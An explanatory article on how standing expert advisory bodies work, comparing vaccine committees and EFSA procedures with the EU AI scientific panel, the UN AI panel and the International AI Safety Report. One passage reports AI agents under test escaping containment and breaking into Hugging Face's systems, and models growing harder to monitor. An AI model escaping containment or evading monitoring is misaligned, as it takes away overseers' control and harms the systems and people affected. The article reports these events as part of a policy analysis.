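# Standing expert advisory bodies for AI safety decisions: review protocols, evidence briefs and the option to abstain

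## What is a standing expert advisory body, and how is one set up?

A standing expert advisory body is a permanent panel of outside specialists that repeatedly advises a government under fixed terms but does not make the decisions. Governments keep such panels for decisions that depend on technical evidence, such as those on vaccines, nuclear safety and air quality. The European Union and the United Nations have set up panels for artificial intelligence (AI). Health panels have the most developed procedures. Most countries now have a committee of doctors, epidemiologists and other specialists that advises the health ministry on which vaccines to offer, to whom and at what age.

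A government might face a similar decision about AI, such as whether to let a developer release a new model without a filter that blocks requests for help with growing a dangerous virus. Officials would need to know how much the unfiltered model would help someone with no training in biology, how often the filter misses a harmful request when a determined user rephrases it, and how many legitimate researchers it would turn away. Few civil servants can answer these questions on their own. The developer knows the most about the model, but both it and its rivals stand to gain or lose by the answer. Outside academics may disagree, and officials cannot easily tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about politics. The question will also come up again with the next model, when what officials learned the first time should still be useful.

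Duclos (2010), in *National Immunization Technical Advisory Groups (NITAGs)*, a guide from the World Health Organization (WHO), compared permanent vaccine committees with temporary task forces on single diseases. The task forces, he argued, consist of specialists in one disease and advocates for action on it, and they often make recommendations without considering the rest of the immunisation programme. A permanent group can also help officials withstand lobbying from industry or opponents of vaccination, and a credible procedure makes the resulting policy easier to defend. In return, the government gives up some control and has to accept some delay. A minister without such a group could decide immediately, though Duclos doubted that the decision would be good.

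### How it differs from a regulator, a commission, a forum and a laboratory

A regulator has legal powers. In the vaccine field, it licenses products, inspects factories and monitors products on sale for harm. A regulator with the right powers could forbid the release of the AI model, whereas an advisory body could only advise the minister to make the filter a condition of release. A one-off commission may have the same expertise as a standing body, but it dissolves after answering its question, so nobody is responsible for revising the answer when new evidence arrives.

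In a stakeholder forum, members speak for the organisations that sent them. The closest equivalent in vaccine policy is the Inter-agency Coordinating Committee, which countries set up to qualify for money from Gavi, the international vaccine fund. These committees coordinate funding, planning and advocacy, but Duclos observed that some governments without a technical group had also turned to them for technical advice, which they were not designed to give.

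A testing institute produces measurements. In vaccine policy, the national control laboratory does this job by checking the vaccines themselves. An AI testing institute would attack the filter and report how often it failed. The advisory body would consider that result alongside the other evidence and advise on what to do. Keeping the two jobs separate means the panel doesn't have to judge the quality of its own tests.

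Advisory bodies also differ in whether they recommend action. An assessment reports what is known and how certain it is, and a recommendation adds advice on what to do. The UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) covers both, since it applies to any committee that "assesses and/or advises" on data from any field. For the filter, an assessment might state that it stops most untrained users but few skilled ones, and that the evidence on skilled users is limited. Whether to require the filter also depends on its cost, the burden on legitimate researchers, the alternatives and what other countries do. Duclos's list of what a vaccine committee should consider similarly includes both the burden of the disease and the efficacy of the vaccine, and affordability, public acceptance and the policies of other countries.

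An Israeli case shows how much a recommendation can add to the technical findings. *The National Immunization Technical Advisory Group in Israel* (Stein-Zamir and Rishpon, 2021) describes the introduction of a pneumococcal vaccine for infants in 2009. The manufacturer recommended three doses and a booster, but the Israeli committee recommended two doses and a booster, based on local disease patterns as well as the scientific literature. Many countries now use the committee's schedule for the vaccine's successor.

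### How vaccine committees became the model

The oldest of these committees is Britain's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation. It began as an advisory board on polio immunisation and became the Joint Committee in 1963, according to a history published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). It gained a statutory basis under the National Health Service Act of 1977.

The United States first used temporary committees, which the Public Health Service convened as questions came up in the 1940s and 1950s (Smith, Hinman and Pickering, 2014, *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). When Jonas Salk's polio vaccine arrived in 1955, the Service gathered experts from public health, medicine, universities and the vaccine industry to consider how to use it. More such groups followed during the "Cutter incident", in which recipients developed paralytic polio because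 one manufacturer had failed to inactivate all the live poliovirus in its vaccine. The Surgeon General set up the permanent Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) in 1964. Canada's committee dates from the same year. *Canada's National Advisory Committee on Immunization (NACI) in 2025* notes that it is much older than the international definition it now fits.

WHO calls such a committee a National Immunization Technical Advisory Group, or NITAG. The idea spread slowly at first. Israel set up its group in 1974, and some other countries had official vaccine advisers by the 1980s, but *National immunization technical advisory groups (NITAGs) in the WHO Eastern Mediterranean Region* (Sume, Quamrul and colleagues, 2024) describes these bodies as unstructured and usually not independent. Deliberate support began in 2008 with SIVAC (Supporting Independent Immunization and Vaccine Advisory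 Committees), a programme of the Agence de Médecine Préventive in Paris. *Strengthening National Immunization Technical Advisory Groups* (Henaff, Dumolard and colleagues, 2025) credits SIVAC with helping to establish or strengthen more than 20 groups over ten years, with money from the Gates Foundation and Gavi. When the programme ended in 2017, WHO and regional partners took over the work.

In May 2012 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of WHO, endorsed the *Global Vaccine Action Plan*. The plan urged governments to create or strengthen independent groups of this kind, partly so that countries would depend less on outside bodies for policy guidance. According to Stein-Zamir and Rishpon, its goal was for every country to have a NITAG, or access to one, by 2020. Access to a shared group matters for small states, which may not have enough specialists for their own committee. A single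 Caribbean group now serves 22 countries and territories. Duclos had foreseen such sharing, provided that governments were willing to accept advice from beyond their borders and the shared group understood each country's circumstances. Governments with few AI specialists would also have to choose between forming their own body and sharing one.

### The six criteria

Each year WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, send every government a joint questionnaire on immunisation, which includes questions about its NITAG. Duclos, Dumolard and colleagues (2013), in *Progress in the establishment and strengthening of national immunization technical advisory groups*, set out the six criteria behind those questions:

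1. a legislative or administrative basis for the group
2. formal written terms of reference
3. at least five areas of expertise among the core members
4. at least one meeting a year
5. an agenda and background documents that reach members at least a week before each meeting
6. mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest

By 2023, 68 per cent of reporting countries had a group that met all six.

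A legal basis protects a group from lapsing when the official who championed it moves on. Duclos recommended a ministerial decree or, if necessary, legislation, and expected this to help secure a budget too. Sume and colleagues report that the groups in Lebanon and Somalia struggled to keep working from 2017 to 2021, probably because of the crises in both countries. They add that groups with a strong legal basis can resume after such a break. A legal basis gives less protection against a government that wants different advice. Henaff and colleagues mention long-established groups that ended because of changes of government, and in the United States the health secretary dismissed every member of ACIP in 2025, although the committee itself continued to exist.

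Written terms of reference prevent disputes over who may ask the questions, who receives the answers and who pays. They also stop a group from drifting into the work of a regulator or a programme manager. Duclos wanted the group to report to a senior health official outside the group, so that its recommendations get proper attention. The NITAG Resource Center's *Template* (2023), a model charter for new groups, adds that the ministry must tell the group, by a set deadline, whether it accepts a recommendation and how it plans to carry it out. The terms for an AI panel would also have to settle, for example, whether the panel may raise a question that no minister has asked and whether it may examine a model before release.

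The expertise requirement is meant to prevent advice that is sound within one discipline but wrong outside it. The questionnaire lists paediatrics, public health, infectious diseases, epidemiology and immunology, and allows for other fields. Fields it omits tend to be missing in practice. *The role of National Immunisation Technical Advisory Groups (NITAGs)*, a study of six countries in Africa, Asia and the Caucasus, found that clinicians dominated the membership and that members were less familiar with economic evaluation, which the questionnaire does not list. A panel of only machine-learning researchers on the virus filter would have a similar gap, since much of the question is about biology.

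The requirement to meet once a year excludes committees that exist only on paper, but it is a very low bar. Duclos advised at least two meetings a year and noted that the British, American and Canadian committees held three or four. An AI panel that met once a year would satisfy the requirement but miss most of the models released between meetings.

Sending papers a week ahead guards against rubber-stamping, because members who first see the evidence in the meeting can do little but react to the presenter's account of it. The model charter suggests two weeks, as does the NITAG Resource Center's *NITAG SOP Guidance Template* (2022), a companion set of operating procedures. The one-week criterion was the least often met of the six in 2023, though it sounds like the easiest. Henaff and colleagues take that as a sign that many groups lack the staff to prepare the papers in time.

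Members disclose their interests because some may stand to profit from the advice they give. Duclos pointed out that many of the best vaccine experts have some relationship with industry, professional associations or government, and that some of the data are available only through working relationships with manufacturers. His guide therefore allows members to have ties and sets restrictions according to the interest. A member with a personal stake in the product under discussion, such as shares in its maker, leaves the room. A member whose personal stake is unrelated to the product may join the discussion but not the decision. If a member's institution holds a research grant connected with the product, the member may answer the chair's questions but takes no part in the decision. An unrelated grant brings no restriction. The scheme would transfer to AI with little change, because many of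 the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or taken research money from them.

The six criteria are a minimum. Governments report for themselves whether their groups meet them, mostly without an outside check, and a group can meet all six and still give poor advice. The criteria also leave out whether the voting members are independent of the ministry and whether the group has dedicated staff, both of which seem to matter a good deal. *Evaluation of National Immunization Technical Advisory Groups (NITAGs) of middle-income countries*, which covers WHO's European region, found three groups whose core members included employees of the health ministry or the immunisation programme, and found no fully functional secretariat. Duclos conceded that his guidance rested on limited robust evidence and drew largely on the experience of committees with good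 reputations. Someone designing an AI panel should probably treat the list as sensible precautions rather than a proven method.

### Who does what

Core members make the recommendation. According to Duclos, successful committees have about 10 to 15, enough to cover the disciplines when someone is absent and few enough for a real discussion. Senior officials appoint them for a fixed term of a few years, and the terms should overlap so that the members do not all leave together. They usually serve unpaid and cannot send a substitute. Each speaks as an individual, not for an employer. The UK Government's *Code of Practice* for its toxicity committee has the same rule, and members must make it clear if they do give an organisation's view.

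Besides its core members, the committee has ex officio and liaison members, who may speak but usually may not vote. Ex officio members attend because they hold a government post, for instance in the medicines regulator or the finance ministry. Liaison members come from professional societies, civil society organisations and international agencies. Both groups supply information during the discussion and then take the recommendation back to the people who must act on it. In Israel, nine ex officio members vote alongside 15 core members, which gives them more than a third of the votes. Other committees usually don't let officials vote, because a government learns less from advice it has voted on. Manufacturers are not members and are not usually observers. The committee may invite them to present data and then continue without them, and an AI panel could treat the developer of the filter in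 the same way.

The chair, who should be a senior and independent core member, runs the meeting and lets each view be heard before the members decide. The chair agrees the agenda with the secretariat, signs the advice and speaks for the group to the ministry. In Ethiopia, according to *The Ethiopian National Immunization Technical Advisory Group (E-NITAG)*, the chair also makes sure that enough members are present at every meeting and that they have declared their interests.

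Much of the work happens before the meeting. A working group of one or two core members and several outside specialists gathers and analyses the evidence on one question, then presents it to the full committee. Only the full committee decides. For the filter, the group might include a virologist and someone whose job is breaking such filters. The secretariat is the staff who prepare the body's agenda, evidence reviews and papers. It also supports the working group, drafts the recommendation for discussion, keeps the minutes and writes the summary for the ministry.

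The secretariat has more influence than its name suggests, because members mostly argue over the draft it gives them. Duclos recommended that the immunisation programme itself provide the secretariat. This is cheap and keeps the advice close to practice, but the officials whose policy is under review then prepare the papers for the review. In the European evaluation, most secretariat staff did the job on top of their ordinary duties, and in Bosnia and Herzegovina the secretary was also the chair.

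A review protocol is a plan that the advisory body fixes before anyone reads the evidence. It states the question, how to search for studies, which studies to include and how to judge them. An evidence grade is a label that shows how much confidence the evidence deserves, and reviewers assign it by stated rules. An evidence brief is a short document that gives decision-makers the question, the findings, how certain the findings are, and the options. Abstention is the advisory body's formal statement, with reasons, that it makes no recommendation for or against an option. This differs from one member abstaining in a committee vote.

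## Which standing bodies advise governments on AI, and what may they say?

Two permanent expert panels now advise governments on AI, one in the European Union and one at the United Nations. A third group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit of governments in 2023. The EU panel can warn a regulator about a particular model. The UN panel and the Safety Report provide assessments for all governments but do not recommend what to do.

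### The EU scientific panel

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces its rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 68*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition of the Act, requires the Commission to set up a scientific panel to support this work. The panel advises on how to test models and on which of them carry "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models. It may also warn the AI Office about a model.

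The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the scientific panel, including a cap of 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Applications were open from June to September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and the Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026.

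A group of 60 is at least four times the size of a typical vaccine committee and too large to discuss every question in detail. The Commission may therefore appoint a rapporteur to lead each task, along with two contributors. This resembles a vaccine committee's working group, but a working group leaves decisions to the full committee. The EU regulation requires a vote of the whole panel to issue a formal warning, but leaves the procedure for ordinary opinions to the panel's own rules. It does not specify whether the other 57 members must approve an opinion drafted by three.

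National authorities that supervise AI products can also ask for the panel's help, so countries share its experts much as small states share a vaccine committee. They send the request to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and must give reasons if it refuses. The Office must consider how much time the experts have and whether every country is getting fair access to them.

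The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary fields. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, blamed the quotas on national governments, whose approval the Commission needed for the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for gaps in expertise, and to look for people outside the AI companies who had tested advanced models.

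The European Commission's list of members includes nationals of all 27 EU countries. By the Commission's count, 49 of the 60 members are nationals of the EU, Iceland or Norway, one more than the minimum. The members include evaluators of the kind Zenner had in mind, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded another, FAR.AI. Two others, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, have worked on biosecurity and could help with a question like the virus filter. The quotas do not seem to have kept such specialists out, though the list does not show whom the Commission would have chosen without quotas.

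The AI Office has a good deal of influence over how the panel works. It provides the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them before the members adopt them. The Commission chooses the rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, and appoints the chair after the members recommend one. The members recommended Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The AI Office therefore helps to organise the advice it receives, as with the secretariats that Duclos recommended for vaccine committees.

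The regulation still lets members prepare a warning or take up another task on their own initiative at any time. But it provides pay only for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who investigate a model on their own initiative are unpaid. Most vaccine advisers are unpaid too, but a secretariat or working group usually assembles published studies for them. A member who suspects a problem with a new AI model may have to produce much of the evidence themselves.

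### How a warning about a model reaches a decision

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the law's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets these conditions if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack.

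Suppose a developer releases the model from the earlier example in the EU without its virus filter. A few panel members try it and suspect that it gives untrained users practical help with growing a dangerous virus. Reason to suspect is a fairly low standard, and it has to be low for the warning to come before the harm. The members do not need to prove that anybody has succeeded with the model's help, but they would want to see the developer's own tests before accusing the developer.

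They cannot demand those tests themselves. A rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) agree. The rapporteur has to show that the panel needs the documents for its task and that the request goes no further than the task requires. Since the Commission appoints rapporteurs, members who begin on their own initiative may need its cooperation to make the request. They could gather other evidence through a public hearing, which the chair may ask the secretariat to organise if three members want one.

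The AI Office has two weeks to process the panel's request for documents. It weighs the panel's need for them against the developer's trade secrets, and must explain any refusal to the panel. If it agrees, the Commission may send the developer a formal request under *Article 91* (European Commission edition). The developer must supply the documents, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

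Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may then read the documents, and only for a limited time. A qualified alert needs a simple majority of all the members, which is 31 when every seat is filled. At least 28 of those votes would therefore come from people who had not read the confidential evidence and would depend on what their three colleagues could tell them without breaching confidentiality. The restriction protects sensitive information, which is important when the question concerns dangerous viruses, but it also weakens the full panel's vote as a check. In a vaccine committee, by contrast, every member has the papers and can ask the working group awkward questions about a study.

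The draft alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. Members may add other information they consider relevant. They need not grade the evidence, explain how they searched for it, record dissent or propose a remedy. An alert based on a few hours of testing by one member could look much like one based on a controlled trial, unless members choose to explain the difference.

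After the vote, the panel sends the alert through a secure system, which it can also use to correct or withdraw the alert. The AI Office again has two weeks, starting when the alert is complete. If the Office asks for more information, the alert is not complete until the answer arrives. If the Office used both two-week periods in full, it would take four weeks, not counting the time the developer took to reply and the panel took to draft and vote. That is quick for public administration, but a model available to millions of people could have large effects in that time.

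The Office can then open an inquiry or close the alert. *Recital 163* (European Commission edition), one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but under the binding articles the Commission only "may" use its powers after an alert. Under the regulation, the AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for help, but not when it closes an alert. If the panel never learns why an alert failed, it will find it hard to write a better one. The model charter for vaccine committees, by contrast, obliges the ministry to respond to a recommendation.

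If the Office proceeds, it informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and a rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on its measures. The Commission can request documents or ask the developer to change something. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, also allows it to test the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and to appoint members of the panel as testers. In the case of the virus filter, the same experts could therefore be both testers and advisers. Before appointing a member as a tester, the regulation requires the Commission to consider whether the job would compromise that member's current work for the panel, and to reassign the work if it would.

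### What happens when the panel does not issue an alert

There is no alert if a draft gets only 30 votes, if members examine the model and find it safe, if they decide they cannot tell, or if they never look at it. In each case the model stays on sale by default, but officials would want to respond differently. They might be justified in moving on to another model if members found this one safe, and would have good reason to order more tests if members found the evidence too thin.

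A formal abstention would distinguish these cases, but the regulation does not provide for one. Members could write an opinion to the same effect, which the secretariat would normally have to publish, but nothing prompts them to do so when an alert fails.

The panel could fill the gap itself by using its rules of procedure to require evidence grades and a reasoned statement whenever members drop an alert. The rules have to cover how members carry out their tasks and how they vote, including by a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The regulation requires the panel to publish the rules, but the European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists none. The Advisory Forum, the Act's stakeholder body for industry, academia and civil society, adopted its own rules on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter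 #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### What the EU panel has done so far

The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times's *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office first used them on 29 August, when it asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The Office does not need a request from the panel to do this.

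On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about losses of control over AI agents. In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reported similar escapes during its own tests. The agenda also covered whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

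The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 6 November, the Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether each case had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

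Virkkunen explained the purpose to journalists in Lisbon a few days later. As ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had been filing the incident reports the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Published research could not have filled these gaps. An expert panel can help here by working out what to ask, well before it has enough evidence to recommend anything.

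The episode also suggests that the panel's informal influence may matter as much as its formal powers. The Commission says the panel added questions to the AI Office's own requests, and does not mention a separate request backed by a third of the members. Adding questions is faster than making a separate request, and it works as long as the Office wants the panel's help. The formal powers would matter if the Office were reluctant to act, but nobody has yet seen how they work in that situation.

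The panel next met on 23 November, for the first time in person. It discussed the scope of its initial work on testing, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The last category would include the virus filter. The Commission mentions no qualified alert or published opinion in its account of the meeting. Their absence is weak evidence about how useful the panel will be, because the members had been in post for less than six months and were still choosing topics.

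The Commission also takes advice on AI from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which has a more settled procedure. In November 2026 the group published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on governing AI for safety, security and human agency. The group works on request or on its own initiative. Its secretariat first defines what the Commission needs, a separate team gathers and analyses the relevant knowledge, and the group then writes policy recommendations. This keeps the people who collect the evidence separate from those who advise on it. The scientific panel could adopt a similar sequence, but it would need a much faster version for incidents like those of the summer.

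### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American vote matters more than the margin because many leading AI developers are American and the panel has no power to demand information from them.

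The UN panel's mandate covers only non-military AI and provides for a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe policy. The panel could therefore assess the evidence on the virus filter, but could not advise a government to require it. A health ministry would find this frustrating in a vaccine committee, but the UN panel writes for nearly 200 governments, which have different laws and depend on foreign technology to different degrees. A single recommendation would suit few of them, and trying to agree on one could easily turn into a negotiation between states.

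The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, to coincide with a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. It presented the report as the broad consensus of its members, a common formula that allows individuals to disagree with particular statements. Readers can infer that most members found the text acceptable, but not how strong the evidence is for each finding, since members may agree on one point because of dozens of experiments and on another because they share a hunch. Evidence grades would show the difference.

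The report also identifies gaps in the evidence, and the panel plans to add briefs on single themes. These may prove more useful to officials than the yearly report, because an official who has to decide about the virus filter needs a few pages on that question before the next annual report comes out.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on the drafts. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models, provides the secretariat.

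Written principles and procedures divide the work among these groups. The independent writers, led by Bengio, have the final say on the content. A government's nominee can object to a sentence but cannot veto it, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line. Giving the writers the final say makes the report quicker to produce and harder for any one government to weaken. But governments may also find the report easier to ignore, because none has formally accepted its findings.

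The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026. It reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments might manage them, without recommending particular policies. It also discusses the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. The report describes uncertainty in ordinary words rather than on a fixed scale, so readers who want to compare the evidence for two risks must read both chapters and judge for themselves.

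A yearly report is slow for this field. Bengio's team published two shorter updates on new capabilities and safeguards in October and November 2025, between the first and second editions. Similarly, when new data arrive between regular reviews, vaccine committees can reconsider one recommendation without rewriting the whole vaccination schedule.

Bengio is also a member of the EU's scientific panel. Some overlap in membership is probably unavoidable while few people know both the technology and its risks, and it helps the bodies share findings quickly. But when two reports agree, officials should remember that both may partly reflect the views of the same people.

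### National committees and proposals for new bodies

A national committee can go further than the international ones because it advises a single government that has the power to act. In 2020, the US Congress passed a law providing for a National AI Advisory Committee. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members, and the committee makes recommendations to the President. Its remit includes economic competitiveness, research and the workforce. That breadth suits national strategy, but a decision about one model's virus filter would need a group with a narrower remit and access to the developer's test results.

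In 2024, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative argued that no single body could produce scientific agreement on the risks of AI. They proposed that the UN run a broad process that closely involves member states, to give the results legitimacy. Independent scientists would separately write a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced systems, where speed and expertise matter more.

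Events have roughly followed this plan, with the UN panel in the first role and the Safety Report in the second. The UN panel is less political than the proposal envisaged, since its members do not represent states. Under the plan, both bodies would produce assessments, so a government that had read them would still need someone to advise it on whether to require the filter.

Other proposals would give governments more ways to check what developers tell them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the strictest duties under the AI Act depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests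 with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Verification would help the scientific panel directly, because the quality of its advice on a model is limited by the quality of the test results it receives.

The table compares the existing international bodies. It lists the EU panel's ordinary advice separately from its alerts, because the AI Office has a deadline only for the alerts.

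| Body | Who asks | Who appoints | What it may say | Is evidence graded? | Is abstention provided for? | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel: advice | The AI Office, national authorities through the AI Office, or the members themselves | The European Commission | Opinions and recommendations | The regulation does not require it | No form in the regulation | Nobody, under the regulation |
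| EU scientific panel: qualified alert | The members themselves | The European Commission | A reasoned warning about a general-purpose model | The regulation does not require it | No form in the regulation | The AI Office, within two weeks of a complete alert, but without a duty to give reasons for closing it |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, through a standing mandate | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Assessments that do not prescribe policy | The mandate does not require it | Not applicable, because it makes no recommendations | Nobody |
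| International AI Safety Report | The governments that support it | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel; the chair leads the writers | An assessment without policy recommendations | In words, without a fixed scale | Not applicable, because it makes no recommendations | Nobody |

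## How does a question become a written recommendation?

Vaccine committees turn a question into a recommendation through a fixed series of steps, and most of the steps are meant to prevent a particular bias. The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), which advises WHO, has at least 15 unpaid members. WHO encourages national immunization technical advisory groups (NITAGs) to adapt SAGE's global advice to their own countries. A WHO manual describes SAGE's procedure in detail (WHO, 2024).

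SAGE's decision on single-dose vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) illustrates these steps. HPV generally spreads through sex and causes cervical cancer. The usual schedules had two or three doses, and many girls never came back for the second. In October 2019 SAGE considered whether one dose would be enough and concluded that the evidence was too limited to decide. It returned to the question in April 2022, when results from new trials had begun to appear, and recommended a single dose. WHO's *Evidence to recommendations framework* (2022) records the reasoning on a standard form. The manual appeared two years after the decision, so the procedure it describes may differ from the one that applied in 2022.

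### Choosing the topic and framing the question

Throughout the year, SAGE's secretariat collects requests for advice from WHO's regional offices, partner organisations and SAGE members. Once a year it reviews them with the chair and the managers of WHO's immunisation department. The department's director decides which topics SAGE will take up over the next 12 to 24 months, and WHO publishes the list. This makes it harder for a manufacturer or a campaign to push its product up the agenda unnoticed. It protects less against an official's own blind spots, because the director chooses which questions the department gets advice on.

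Policy questions are usually too broad to research directly, so a working group restates them in terms of population, intervention, comparison and outcomes (PICO). Without this step, reviewers could drift towards the version of the question whose answer they liked best. In the HPV case, the population was mainly girls aged 9 to 14, though the question also covered boys and older adults. The intervention was one dose of any of four vaccines, and the comparison was no vaccination. The outcomes included cervical cancer, genital warts and antibodies in the blood.

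The choice of comparison, made before anyone reads the studies, can determine the answer. A country with no HPV programme needs to know whether one dose is better than none, while a country that already gives two doses needs to know what it would lose by dropping the second. WHO's manual mentions both comparisons. SAGE's form compares one dose only with no vaccination, so its finding that the benefits outweigh the harms doesn't answer the second country's question, which would require comparing one dose with two. A panel on the virus filter would similarly have to choose between comparing it with no filter and comparing it with a cheaper one.

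The working group also rates the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9. Only outcomes that score 7 or more, which are considered critical, influence the recommendation or the overall rating of certainty. The group should rate the outcomes before seeing the results, because reviewers who already know that a vaccine prevents infection but not severe disease may be tempted to rate infection as more important. For a new vaccine, the group must consider at least how well it works, how safe it is and how long protection lasts.

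As an exception to this rule, the working group may change the ranking after its first look at the literature, because a serious side effect may come to light only then. The exception is sensible, but it would also let a group raise the rank of an outcome that happened to look good. The HPV form allows even more discretion, since it introduces its list of clinical outcomes with the words "including, but not limited to".

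### Writing the protocol first

The PICO question goes into the review protocol along with the inclusion criteria and the methods, including how reviewers will extract data and combine results. Reviewers who make these choices after seeing the studies can bias the conclusion without meaning to, for example by finding good reasons to exclude the one trial that disagrees with the rest. A published protocol also lets outsiders check whether the reviewers kept to the plan. Advance registration of a protocol is one of the seven critical items in AMSTAR 2, a tool SAGE uses to appraise existing reviews.

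The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, has worked out in more detail what such a plan should contain. Its *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2023) names two errors that a protocol guards against. The first is inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as if it had come first. The second is confirmation bias, the tendency to concentrate on evidence that fits one's expectations.

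EFSA requires its experts to finish the protocol before the assessment starts. They may amend it later, even for lack of time or money, but they must report and explain each change. Ideally, they also estimate how the change affected the result. This seems a better way to handle surprises than allowing a working group to re-rank its outcomes, because readers can see what changed and judge whether new evidence justified it.

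The guidance covers "generic" assessments, those that do not concern a company's application for a specific product. For applications, legislation and existing guidance already fix most of the methods. Generic questions vary so much that PICO often fits them badly. PICO works best for comparing two treatments, whereas EFSA may need to estimate how much of a contaminant reaches consumers. More and colleagues therefore recommend different headings, known as APRIO: agent, pathway, receptor, intervention and output. For a pesticide, the agent is the chemical, the pathway is food and the receptor is the consumer. The intervention might be a spraying technique that uses less of the chemical, and the output an estimate of how much of it people eat. APRIO may also suit questions about how an AI model could lead to harm better than PICO does.

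For each question, EFSA's protocol also states where the answer will come from, such as published studies, databases, models or expert judgement. Expert judgement may be collected informally or through a structured procedure. The experts have to decide in advance how they will deal with uncertainty at each step. This is useful in fields with few trials, because it holds expert opinion to the same rules as other evidence instead of letting it fill gaps without being disclosed.

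EFSA allows a protocol to be a brief outline of the questions and the approach, or to specify every search term and statistical test. If the experts know too little about the available evidence to plan in detail, or the deadline is too close, they can write the protocol in phases, finishing each phase before they begin the corresponding part of the work. For recurring questions, EFSA can reuse a standard protocol with small changes, and it has since drawn up a set for plant pests and diseases in *Standard protocols for plant health scientific assessments*. A body that assesses one AI model after another could save a lot of time in the same way.

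EFSA tested a draft of the guidance on 21 assessments over a year from June 2020. Staff completed the feedback questionnaire for 13 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the draft 3.4 for structure, 3.0 for clarity, and 2.3 for both user-friendliness and examples. In response, EFSA added a template that takes users through the plan step by step. The trial did not measure whether the protocols made the assessments' conclusions more accurate or less biased.

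### Finding and judging the studies

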